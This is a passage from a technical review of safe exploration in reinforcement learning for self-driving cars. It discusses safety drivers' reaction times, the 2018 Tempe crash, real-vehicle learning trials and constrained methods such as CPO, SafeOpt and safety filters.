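Unlike the safety driver, who accepted the job, pedestrians haven't agreed to take part in exploration, and they usually can't know that an approaching car is testing new actions. Pedestrians don't individually agree to share the road with learner drivers either, but legislatures accept that risk for them and set conditions, such as a licensed supervisor. Exploration could be legitimate on the same basis if a public authority examined the trial first.

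In 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board named the state's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing as a contributing factor, and noted that federal guidance gave no means of evaluating an automated driving system. Other road users haven't consented to such trials. That doesn't make a crash more likely, but it does raise the standard of evidence that the organisers owe them.

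### Rare crashes and outdated evidence

Average return can be misleading during training, just as it is when ranking finished controllers. Suppose following other cars more closely gains 0.5 points per drive but causes a crash once in 10,000 drives, and each crash carries a penalty of 1,000 points. The expected loss is only 0.1 points per drive, so training favors following closely. A penalty of 10,000 would reverse this, but only after a crash occurs in training, and a batch of 1,000 drives has about a 90% chance of containing no crashes.

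Amodei and colleagues list alternatives to maximising average reward, such as optimising the worst case, limiting the probability of very bad outcomes or penalising variance. These change the learner's goal but don't give it more data about crashes. Engineers can make dangerous situations common in a simulator, but collecting more crash data on real roads requires more real crashes.

After N drives without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/N, but this limit holds only for the controller that made those drives. A PPO learner that takes ten steps a second and updates after every 4,096 steps drives each version of its controller for less than seven minutes.

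Earlier drives do remain informative if an update is small. The difficulty is to say how informative. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how much the probability of any event can change between two controllers:

change ≤ √(KL / 2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the whole drive. The racing study by Elgouhary and El-Wakeel used a target of 0.015 per step. Over 200 steps, or 20 seconds, this adds up to 3, and √(3/2) is 1.22. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the limit rules out nothing. To guarantee that an update raises the crash probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, the divergence would have to stay below about 0.00000001 per step. This is a worst case, and most small updates surely change the crash rate much less than it allows. But an engineer who relies on this is making an assumption about the new controller without having tested it.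 Amodei and colleagues treat safe incremental updates as a research problem for systems that keep learning after deployment.

### What learning cost in a simulator

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how much damage different learners do during training in MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles road maps from building blocks and adds traffic and obstacles. Soft actor-critic (SAC) rewards the controller for varied actions as well as for good driving, and DSAC is a variant that predicts the spread of returns. H-DSAC, the new method, receives no reward. Instead, a human watches the drive and overrides bad actions, and the critic learns to rate the human's action at +1 and the overridden one at −1. The last column is the reported training cost divided by the number of steps.

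| Driver during training | Steps | Safety cost | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 45.1 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 7.9 |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 7.4 |
| H-DSAC with a human intervening | 50,000 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Human alone | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 |

The total for PPO is about 1,400 times that of H-DSAC, but PPO drove 20 times as many steps. Per step, the ratio is about 70. For DSAC, the method most similar to the supervised H-DSAC, it is about 12. Part of that gap arises because the human drove 14,800 of H-DSAC's 50,000 steps. The PPO total also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21,110.

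A cost of 45,120 may count some crashes more than once. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) describes the total on this benchmark as the number of crashes during training, and Li and colleagues add one point per collision. But according to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the program checks at every step whether a crash flag is set, and in its safety environment a crash doesn't end the drive. If the flag stays set while a car scrapes along an obstacle for ten steps, that one contact adds ten points. The documentation doesn't specify how long the flag stays set. Repeated counting would probably inflate PPO's total more than the human's, because a human tends to steer away after touching something.

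The environment is also far more dangerous than a normal road. In an earlier MetaDrive experiment, reported in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), 30,000 steps took about 50 minutes, or ten steps a second. At that rate, even the human driving alone in Li and colleagues' comparison incurred a cost every 3.6 minutes. The results show that unsupervised learners crash many times more often than supervised ones under the same conditions, but we can't use them to predict a crash rate on real roads.

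Supervising the learner took a lot of work. In the 2022 experiment, a human kept both hands on the wheel and overrode the learner in about 8,300 of the 30,000 steps. Li and colleagues later trained a real vehicle on campus roads in the same way, and the operators also had to take over often at the start.

### Why a safety driver is a limited safeguard

A safety driver needs time to react. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how people take over from automated cars. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It averaged 1.14 seconds over 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, and 2.72 seconds across published studies, whose averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average. In one of the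 studies they tabulate, young drivers without a distraction took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car with a 3-degree heading error moves 1.8 m sideways in 1.14 seconds and 4.3 m in 2.72 seconds, which is more than a full lane. At 10 km/h, the same error moves it only 0.4 m in 2.72 seconds. A safety driver who is a good safeguard in a car park can therefore be almost no safeguard on a motorway, even with the same controller and the same exploration noise.

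These takeover times also start with a takeover request. A controller that tries a random action doesn't detect that the action is dangerous, so it gives no warning, and the driver has to notice the error before reacting. But a trained driver who watches the road with both hands on the wheel may react faster than participants in many of these studies, some of whom were reading or watching videos.

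That advantage is hard to maintain because drivers have less to do as the controller improves, which makes it harder for them to stay attentive. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of takeovers under distraction, cites evidence that long periods of passive monitoring reduce vigilance, slow reactions and increase the risk of a crash when the automation fails.

Random exploration also keeps the driver from anticipating errors. A driver can learn where a fixed controller struggles; all eight controllers in Oksanen's tractor trial, for example, made their largest errors at the same places. An exploring controller may take a junction well nine times and swerve on the tenth, and at first the swerve looks like the harmless variations before it. If the driver corrects every small deviation, the learner never observes where its actions lead, but waiting uses up the time needed to react. Amodei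 and colleagues expect human oversight of exploration to run into the same limits, because the learner may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for a person to judge.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted for automated driving struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber was road-testing a system under development and relied on a person in the driver's seat to catch its errors, so the crash is evidence about safety drivers. It doesn't show what happens when a learner tries random actions, because the system wasn't learning by exploration during the test.

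According to the NTSB, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 m away and travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). It never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It was also designed not to make an emergency stop to soften an unavoidable collision, and relied on the operator to brake instead. The operator, who had been glancing down towards her phone, looked back at the road about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

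She therefore took about one second to react, close to the manufacturers' average, but she started reacting far too late. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

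The company had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one less than five months before the crash. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats the case as a problem of safe exploration, since companies use data from cars on the road to tune their algorithms, and blames neglect of the safety measures more than their technical design. The crash shows that a safety driver is not enough if nobody checks that the driver is watching, though we can't estimate from one crash how often safety drivers fail.

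### The case for small, bounded variations

Not every experiment on a road is reckless. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that people explore carefully all the time. In their examples, a novice helicopter pilot stays low enough to land safely by switching off the helicopter, and a driver who wants to master snow first practises in a wide open space. Amodei and colleagues call this bounded exploration, in which the learner can experiment freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies the idea to a rover that starts from places known to be safe and cautiously extends its range.

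A driver can have enough time to correct a small exploratory steering error. If a program limits the heading error to half a degree, a car at 30 m/s drifts sideways by at most 0.26 m per second. After 2.72 seconds it has drifted 0.71 m and is still inside its lane, but a driver who takes 3.3 seconds to correct it is too late. Variations that human drivers already show, such as keeping a gap of 2.2 seconds instead of 2.0, should add even less risk.

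But the limit has to depend on the situation, because a shift of 0.7 m is harmless on an empty road and may be fatal beside a cyclist. Preprogrammed safety rules are poorly suited to city traffic because, as Amodei and colleagues note, they work well only when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. Designers can, for example, program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground.

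Smaller variations also require more driving. With noise one tenth as large, an equally accurate update can take 100 times as many drives. If the danger the noise adds to each drive falls with the square of its size, the total added danger stays the same. The danger per drive may fall faster, because small deviations can stay within the car's safety margin. But each extra drive also carries the ordinary risk of driving. If a car crashes on average once per million kilometres without exploration, extending an experiment from 10,000 to 1,000,000 kilometres raises the expected number of ordinary crashes from 0.01 to one.

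The counter-argument is therefore most convincing for a commercial fleet that would drive those kilometres anyway, because the variations would then add the only new risk. Such a fleet could safely learn a slightly better following distance or a smoother way to hold its lane, but not how to recover from a skid, because its controller would never be allowed to start one.

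## Has a real vehicle learned by trial and error?

Since 2006, engineers have let at least three vehicles with people on board learn to drive by trial and error. All three learned within a few hours, but none did so on a public road at ordinary speed.

The first real vehicle to learn by trial and error learned to steer at Stanford University. In *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007) used neither a simulator nor a model of the car. They used neural fitted Q iteration, which is not a policy-gradient method. A network predicts the total future cost of each possible change to the steering angle, and the car makes the change with the lowest predicted cost. The program stores each step the car has driven and computes a target for it, equal to the cost of that step plus the lowest predicted cost from the next state. It then refits the network to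 all the targets at once and repeats the process.

In *Neural Reinforcment Learning for Control*, Riedmiller describes a car that received no penalty for a step if it was within 5 cm of its path and the steering stayed still, and a penalty of 0.01 otherwise. Straying more than 50 cm counted as a failure and carried a penalty of 1. Four people rode in the car, and another controller served as a fall-back during the learning phases. After less than 20 minutes of driving, the car steered reasonably smoothly and without failures. In *Maschinelles Lernen zur Steuerungsoptimierung eines autonomen Fahrzeugs*, Nikolov reports second-hand that the car drove at up to 9 m/s (32 km/h) and learned for 16 minutes, after which it stayed within 50 cm of its path for a full lap.

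### Wayve's Twizy

The Stanford car followed a satellite-positioning track on an obstacle-free course and received a detailed error signal at every step. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, wanted a learner that needed only a camera and a much simpler reward. Working at Wayve in Cambridge, they fitted a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric car, with motors for the steering and brakes and a single roof camera. The car had to follow its lane along 250 m of private road, and an onboard computer did all the training.

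The controller received the camera image, speed and steering angle, and chose a steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the forward speed. A drive ended when the safety driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the undiscounted return measures the distance driven. With the discount factor of 0.9, however, a reward 20 steps ahead counts for only 12% of its undiscounted value. If the network made ten decisions a second, as the system diagram suggests, the learner mostly optimised the next five or six metres.

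For exploration, they added correlated noise x to the actions of DDPG, the deterministic actor-critic method:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

Here μ is the level the noise returns to, k sets how quickly it returns, σ sets the size of the random part added at each step, and εₜ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. In a simulator, they settled on k = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. Each step then keeps 40% of the previous deviation, so a random push to the left fades to about 6% of its size after three steps. They adjusted the noise for the real car but don't report the new values.

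The choice of noise also affects the safety driver. Kendall and colleagues explain that the driver can more easily anticipate small noise that quickly returns to its mean, while larger noise lets the learner try a wider range of actions. In the simulator, the noise took 250 drives to halve. If they kept that setting on the road, the noise shrank by only 3% over 11 drives.

The network started from random weights, but Kendall and colleagues had first used a simulator that generates random country roads to tune the learning rate, the number of gradient steps and the rule for ending a drive. The real car's totals don't include these simulated drives.

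They tested four controllers on the road and reported the best result for each. A disengagement means the automation switched off, for instance because the safety driver took control.

| Controller | Training drives | Training distance | Training time | Metres per disengagement | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
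| Learned from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from a compressed image | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no disengagement | 0 |

The compressed image came from a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces each image to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image. It learned this from five drives with random actions. The steering network then had far less to learn, which probably explains why it needed fewer drives.

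The car clearly learned more than driving straight ahead, but we can't tell how reliable it became. One disengagement every 7.35 m for 34 disengagements comes to about 250 m, as does one every 22.7 m for 11, so each test was probably a single pass along the road. A controller that needs help every 83 m on average still has a 5% chance of completing such a pass unaided. Reporting only the best result for each controller makes it more likely that a reported pass was lucky. All the tests were also on the road where the car had trained.

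### Undoing a drive

The safety driver ran the experiment with four commands. "Train" started a drive with noise and updated the network, "test" started one without noise, and "done" ended the experiment. "Undo" erased the last drive and restored the network to its earlier state.

Kendall and colleagues needed the undo command because a safety driver sometimes intervenes when the controller has done nothing wrong. A common reason in their trial was that other drivers wanted to use the road. Without the undo command, the learner would have treated such a takeover as a penalty for good lane keeping. But erasing these drives also removed the encounters with traffic from the training data, so the car couldn't learn to handle them.

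They also acknowledge that the learning signal weakens as the car improves, because interventions become rare. Eleven interventions take 81 m of driving at the random controller's rate, but would take 11,000 km at one intervention per 1,000 km. The reward also doesn't depend on reaching a destination, so a learner could increase its score by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain.

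Wayve soon turned to human driving as its main source of training data. Its *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a controller that learned by copying 30 hours of human driving. Wayve tested this controller over 35 km on two urban routes that were not in the training data. Interventions became one training signal among several. A takeover marks the controller's behaviour as bad, and the driver's correction gives the controller an example to copy. Other signals came from labelled images, prediction tasks and simulation. Wayve concluded that a robust controller needs to learn from both demonstrations and mistakes.

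Wayve now trains a general driving model on data from more than 70 countries, according to OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that invests in the company. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports plans to use the system in Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network. It calls the approach end-to-end learning, which turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. This description doesn't show how much of the training still involves trial and error.

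### A campus vehicle in Tianjin

In October 2025, Li and colleagues reported a trial in which an unmanned ground vehicle learned while driving between checkpoints on the campus roads of Tianjin University. It met pedestrians, cyclists and cars as it learned. They used H-DSAC, the method from their simulator comparison that learns from human overrides. The vehicle had a steering wheel and pedals, and the operator could take control at any time.

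The controller chose steering and acceleration from its speed, its position and heading in the lane, 240 distances to surrounding obstacles, the next 30 checkpoints and an instruction such as "turn left". Other software had already located the vehicle and detected the obstacles, which made the learner's task easier than the Twizy's in this respect. To explore, the controller drew its actions from a bell curve, with an entropy bonus that the algorithm adjusted.

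Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which takes about 2.8 hours, though Li and colleagues give the duration as about two hours.

| Training steps | Driving time | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | first 17 minutes | Highly random driving and frequent takeovers |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | up to 67 minutes | Fewer takeovers; straight driving at an unsteady speed |
| About 50,000 | 83 minutes | Takeovers rise when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles appear |
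| 60,000 | 100 minutes | Takeovers fall again |
| 80,000 | 133 minutes | The vehicle completes the training route without a takeover |

The rise near 50,000 steps shows that takeover rates can mislead. The vehicle had needed less and less help on quiet roads, but this didn't mean it could handle traffic. Li and colleagues call random pedestrians and vehicles a natural part of the campus, but they also describe introducing them at this stage, so they may have arranged some of the encounters.

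After training, the vehicle completed the training route and drove a second route on the same campus, where it passed a stationary vehicle and handled a busy junction. Li and colleagues don't state how fast it drove. They report takeovers for the real vehicle but no count of collisions or near misses, so it is hard to judge how dangerous the learning was.

They also didn't train the real vehicle by imitation alone for comparison, so the trial doesn't show how much the vehicle learned by exploring and how much by copying the operator. Their simulator results suggest that copying wouldn't have been enough. A controller trained to copy 50,000 steps of human driving never reached its destination, while H-DSAC reached it in 83% of test drives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, have since added a program that checks each proposed action and corrects it if necessary before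 the vehicle acts.

### Racing cars that can afford to crash

Small cars can learn with less supervision because their crashes do little damage. Nikolov describes a one-tenth-scale model car that learned to steer in three minutes at about 1 m/s, with a classical steering law limiting which actions it could try. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) let a car of the same scale hit the walls as it practised on indoor tracks lined with flexible duct hose, one of them about 13 m long and 2 m wide. After each crash, a separate controller moved the car back to a drivable position and the learner continued, so nobody had to intervene once training had begun. The reward was the car's speed, minus a penalty for collisions that grew with the speed just before impact.

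Honda and colleagues noticed that most learning programs overstate the cost of such crashes. The programs treat a collision as the end of the drive and count everything after it as zero, even though this car was driving again within seconds. ReBound instead gives an action that causes a crash the value

r + γᴸ · V(state after recovery)

where r is the immediate reward, including the collision penalty, and L is the number of steps until the learner drives again. Suppose γ = 0.99, the value of driving on after the recovery is 50, and the recovery takes three seconds. At 20 steps a second, L is 61, and the crash keeps about 27 of the 50 points. The usual method would give it none of them.

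This matters for racing because the fastest line runs close to the walls, and a learner that overestimates the harm of touching them stays too far away. Honda and colleagues report that their car learned to drive faster than it did with conventional value learning or with a model-based controller. The same formula would be dangerous on a road because it assumes that the car always recovers and that a crash does little harm beyond lost time.

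Other small-car projects relied on more prior knowledge. Honda and colleagues mention FastRLAP, which started with pretrained image processing, and a system by Hildisch and colleagues, which used a baseline controller to return the car to its path after it left the track.

### From these trials to public traffic

In all of these trials, the learner could fail often without doing much harm, which is much harder to arrange in public traffic. With the manufacturers' average takeover time of 1.14 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², a safety driver can stop a car within about 4 m from 10 km/h, but needs about 32 m from 50 km/h. The Stanford car would have needed about 17 m from its top speed, and its course had no obstacles. Honda and colleagues' car had no safety driver, but walls kept it on the track whenever it made a mistake.

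The trials also involved few encounters with other road users. Only the Tianjin vehicle learned to deal with them, on one campus and at an unknown speed. None of the trials tested how strangers at a busy junction respond to a car that varies its behaviour to learn.

The longest run is very short by road-safety standards. If the Tianjin vehicle averaged 10 km/h, it covered about 28 km in training. Even for a fixed controller, 28 km without a collision would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one collision every 9 km.

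## How far can exploration on a vehicle be made safe?

Such short trials can't establish a crash rate, so engineers try to make exploration safe by restricting what the learner can do on the road. They use five main methods, often in combination, and any guarantee these methods give depends on an assumption.

| Method | Restriction | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained objective | Average cost must stay below a limit | The learner estimates costs accurately | The limit holds on average once training has converged |
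| SafeOpt | The learner tries only settings that a model predicts to be safe | Similar settings drive similarly | With high probability, every setting tried is safe |
| Safety filter | A program replaces unsafe actions | The program's model of the car and of other road users is right | No violation at the moments the program checks |
| Human intervention | A person overrides unsafe actions | The person notices and reacts in time | None |
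| Demonstrations | The learner stays close to human driving | The road resembles the demonstrations | None |

### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process scores harm separately from good driving. If J(θ) is the expected return and C(θ) the expected cost of a drive, the learner has to

maximise J(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ d

where d is the limit. If each collision costs 1, C(θ) is the expected number of collisions per drive.

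The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier. The learner improves θ on J(θ) − λ(C(θ) − d) and regularly updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(θ) − d))

Suppose d = 0.01, λ = 10 and η = 500. If 3% of recent drives had a collision, λ rises to 20, so the learner now loses 20 points for a collision instead of 10. If the rate then falls to 0.4%, λ drops to 17. The designer chooses a tolerable collision rate and the program adjusts the penalty to meet it, which avoids much of the guesswork that Knox and colleagues criticised.

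But a limit of 0.01 permits one collision in every 100 drives. A fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day could have 100 collisions a day and still comply, even if every one of them involved a cyclist. A much stricter limit is hard to enforce because the learner rarely sees a collision. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations because they have less to learn from as violations become rarer.

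The learner can also break the limit before training converges, because λ rises only after collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) included a Lagrangian learner in its simulated comparison. The learner collided in 10.5% of its training drives on an ordinary two-lane road, and in 81.4% when it had to learn to take an exit.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) applies the limit at every update instead. From the latest drives, it estimates the slope g of the return and the slope b of the cost, then chooses the change Δθ that solves

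maximise g · Δθ subject to C(θ) + b · Δθ ≤ d and KL ≤ δ

The KL bound keeps the change small, as in TRPO. Even so, the guarantee for the new controller has some slack:

C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the most that the new controller's choice of action shifts the expected cost in any one state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the slack is 14 collisions per drive. Actual updates do far less harm than this worst case, but the guarantee alone wouldn't justify trying an update on a road. Hu and colleagues note that CPO is also sensitive to errors from approximation and limited samples.

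### Unsafe events during constrained training

Methods that reuse old experience need fewer drives, but they tend to underestimate costs and explore without regard to them. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses both problems with an algorithm called COX-Q. It shifts each action in the direction indicated by an optimistic estimate from its critics. If the predicted cost already exceeds the limit, it removes any part of the shift that would raise the cost or lower the return. It also shortens any shift that would push the predicted cost over the limit.

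COX-Q was tested in SMARTS, a simulator in which other cars react. Colliding, leaving the road and driving on the wrong side each had a cost of 10, so the limit of 0.01 per drive allowed one such event in 1,000 drives. CAL is an earlier method that uses deliberately pessimistic cost estimates, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration.

| Scenario | Training: COX-Q | Training: CAL | Training: ORAC | 2,000 test drives: COX-Q | 2,000 test drives: CAL | 2,000 test drives: ORAC |
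|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,665 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 103 | 193 | 100 |
| Intersection | 1,123 | 739 | 3,589 | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| T-junction | 1,794 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 21 | 36 | 33 |

COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC. CAL had even fewer in all three scenarios, although COX-Q drove more safely than CAL after training. ORAC's good test result in overtaking is misleading because it ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 drives. These numbers come from a single training run per method and leave out the first 5,120 of 512,000 steps.

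At four decisions a second, COX-Q still had an unsafe event every 71 to 113 seconds of simulated driving. After training, it had 14 to 103 events in 2,000 drives, against a limit of two. Li, Kooij and Spaan set the limit near zero so that the learner would keep reducing its cost. They acknowledge that the method doesn't effectively control the cost early in training, when the critics have little data. They also found that when leaving the road was assigned a lower cost than a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions.

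Warning the controller before a violation might make exploration safer. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested a method called SRPL, which trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until the next violation and gives the prediction to the controller as an extra input. They added SRPL to five constrained algorithms and tested each on 1,000 simulated scenarios from Waymo's recordings and 1,000 from nuPlan. Collisions and road departures each carried a cost of 2.

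| Algorithm | Waymo: cost without SRPL | Waymo: with SRPL | nuPlan: without SRPL | nuPlan: with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.26 | 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.49 | 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

The cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons, but it more than doubled in two. Some of the reductions came with fewer completed trips. On nuPlan, for example, PPO-Lagrangian's success rate fell from 72% to 66%. SRPL's clearest benefit was under sensor noise. Even modest noise raised CPO's cost from about 2 to over 10, but with SRPL it stayed below 3.

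All of these controllers still performed far worse than human drivers. The lowest cost in either set was 1.15, while replaying the human drives gave 0.16 for Waymo and 0.07 for nuPlan. The predictor also learns only from violations that have already happened, so it can't predict crashes unless its training data includes some.

### Trying only settings with a safe lower bound

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, adapts Bayesian optimisation to trials that could do harm. Besides the score, it models a safety measure and computes a pessimistic estimate of it:

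l(θ) = m(θ) − β · s(θ)

Here m is the predicted value, s its uncertainty and β the chosen degree of caution. SafeOpt tries a setting only if l(θ) is above a threshold, so engineers must supply at least one setting they know to be safe. Among the permitted settings that might be the best or might show that further settings are safe, it tries the one with the largest uncertainty s.

For the lane keeper, the safety measure could be the smallest distance to the lane line during a drive, with a threshold of 0.2 m and β = 2. Suppose that before any drives, the model predicts 0 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m for every gain, and treats two gains as similar if they differ by much less than a length scale of 0.2. The first drive uses a gain of −0.4, and its smallest distance to the line is 0.60 m. SafeOpt then tries −0.5, and the smallest distance is 0.65 m.

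| Gain | Prediction after the first drive (m) | Lower bound (m) | Prediction after the second drive (m) | Lower bound (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.53 ± 0.28 | 0.25 | already tried | |
| −0.6 | 0.36 ± 0.48 | −0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.18 | 0.38 |
| −0.7 | 0.19 ± 0.57 | −0.37 | 0.37 ± 0.39 | −0.03 |

After one drive, SafeOpt permits −0.5 but not −0.6. The second drive makes −0.6 acceptable, while −0.7 has to wait for more evidence.

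The guarantee holds only if the safety measure varies as smoothly as the model assumes. With a length scale of 0.1, the lower bound for −0.5 after the first drive would have been −0.11 m, and SafeOpt would not have tested it. Engineers have to choose the length scale before they know how the car behaves at the untested gains. If a delay in the steering makes the car swing abruptly beyond a certain gain, a model that assumes gradual change can permit a dangerous trial. The evidence also applies only to the conditions of the trials, so 0.60 m on a dry, empty road doesn't show that the same gain is safe in rain. Like ordinary Bayesian optimisation, SafeOpt is better for tuning a steering law than for tuning a neural network.

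### Replacing an unsafe action

A safety filter checks each proposed action just before the car executes it and substitutes another if necessary. This works with a controller of any size because the filter doesn't need to know how the controller chose the action.

The simplest filter is a shield, which lists the permitted actions in each situation. In the highway framework of Yan and colleagues, the car can speed up, keep its speed, slow down or change lanes. The shield permits an action according to whether the gaps to nearby cars are long enough. For the car ahead, the basic rule is

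gap > v · t + v² / 2a − v_f² / 2a_f

where v and v_f are the speeds of the car and of the one in front, a and a_f are their maximum braking rates, and t is the reaction time. At 10 m/s behind a car driving at 6 m/s, with t = 0.125 s and both able to brake at 6 m/s², the gap must exceed 6.6 m. If it doesn't, and there is enough room behind, the car must slow down or move to a clear lane. When the shield rejects the learner's first choice, another network that was trained without that action chooses from the rest.

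Yan and colleagues report no collisions during training in any of six simulated tasks. After training, the car completed every drive in the three ordinary tasks without a collision. In the other three, neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into its lane, and 4.6% to 7.3% of drives had a collision. On a road with more lanes and the same kind of disturbance, 13.4% of drives had a collision.

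The rule allows for a leading car that brakes as hard as it can, but not for one that suddenly cuts into the gap. If all the gaps are too short, the shield permits only keeping the current speed, which may also be unsafe. Yan and colleagues don't explain why training remained free of collisions under the same disturbances, even though random exploration would normally make driving more dangerous. The conditions were also favourable, because the program read the exact positions of other cars from the simulator and the car never exceeded 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is very slow for a highway.

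For continuous steering and braking, engineers can use a control barrier function h, which is positive while the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. It might be the distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. The filter accepts an action only if it predicts

h(next) ≥ ρ · h(now), with ρ between 0 and 1

With ρ = 0.9, a car with 2 m to spare can use up 0.2 m in the next step. With 0.5 m to spare, it can use up only 0.05 m, so it has to approach the edge more and more slowly.

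Checking only the next step may reveal a danger too late for a car that needs many metres to stop. A predictive controller therefore simulates several steps ahead. It accepts an action only if the barrier condition holds at every step and the car ends in a state from which a backup controller can keep it safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's return controller serves the same purpose as this backup controller.

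### When the model is wrong

Predictions of the car's movement always contain some error. In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li and colleagues give a bound that shows how the error accumulates. If h falls short of the condition by at most e per step, then after t steps

h(t) ≥ ρᵗ · h(0) − e · (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 and e = 5 cm, the car can eventually be 0.5 m beyond the edge. Engineers could allow for this with an extra half metre of clearance, but only if they know e. The bound also requires that the filter always finds a permitted action, and it applies only at the moments when the filter checks. At ten checks a second, a car driving at 10 m/s moves a metre between checks.

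The main objection to safety filters is that exploration takes the car into situations where engineers know e least well. They can measure e in normal driving, but an unusual steering command may make the tyres slide, and other drivers may respond unpredictably to a car that behaves oddly. Hu and colleagues say that barrier methods can guarantee safety in theory but rely heavily on accurate models, which are hard to build for complex traffic.

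One response is to make the filter more cautious when the model is uncertain. Hu and colleagues train several networks to predict the traffic and, when the predictions are uncertain, treat nearby vehicles as closer than they are. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) instead adjusts the filter according to the driving controller's confidence. In preliminary experiments on F1TENTH, a platform for one-tenth-scale racing cars, this filter allowed laps as fast as those under the most permissive fixed filter in the conditions it was designed for. Outside those conditions, it was as safe as the most cautious fixed filter.

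Both approaches rely on networks to recognise unfamiliar situations, and the networks may fail to do so. Li, Kooij and Spaan name this as the main limitation of COX-Q, because its critics may learn to give similar estimates even for actions close to the edge of their data. A filter is therefore easier to trust for braking distances on dry ground at low speed than for what another road user will do at a junction.

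### Learning from takeovers

A human supervisor can respond to dangers that no barrier function describes, such as a child about to run after a ball. Each takeover also provides training data, as in the Wayve and Tianjin trials.

The action that caused a problem often comes before the one the person overrides. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, a driver who needs 1.14 seconds to take over intervenes about 11 decisions after the first sign of danger. Human-AI copilot optimisation, the method behind the 2022 MetaDrive experiment, therefore estimates the total penalty for future takeovers. If a car approaches a junction too fast and the person takes over there, the method assigns part of the penalty to the car's earlier choice of speed.

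This method has no formal guarantee, because its safety depends on how many dangerous actions the driver misses. If exploration produces one dangerous action per kilometre and the driver misses one in 1,000, the car carries out a dangerous action every 1,000 km. The driver's habits also limit what the car can learn. A driver who always intervenes when the car comes within 2 m of a cyclist leaves no data about passing at 1.5 m. If the learner is trained only to avoid takeovers, it may also learn to favour dangerous actions that the driver tends to miss.

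Replacing the human driver with a program removes fatigue, but the program can also miss dangers. Yan and colleagues tested a learner that handed control to a rule-based driver when an action looked unsafe. The learner still collided in 8.6% of its training drives on an ordinary two-lane road, and in 53.1% when neighbouring cars forced their way in.

### Exploring near demonstrations

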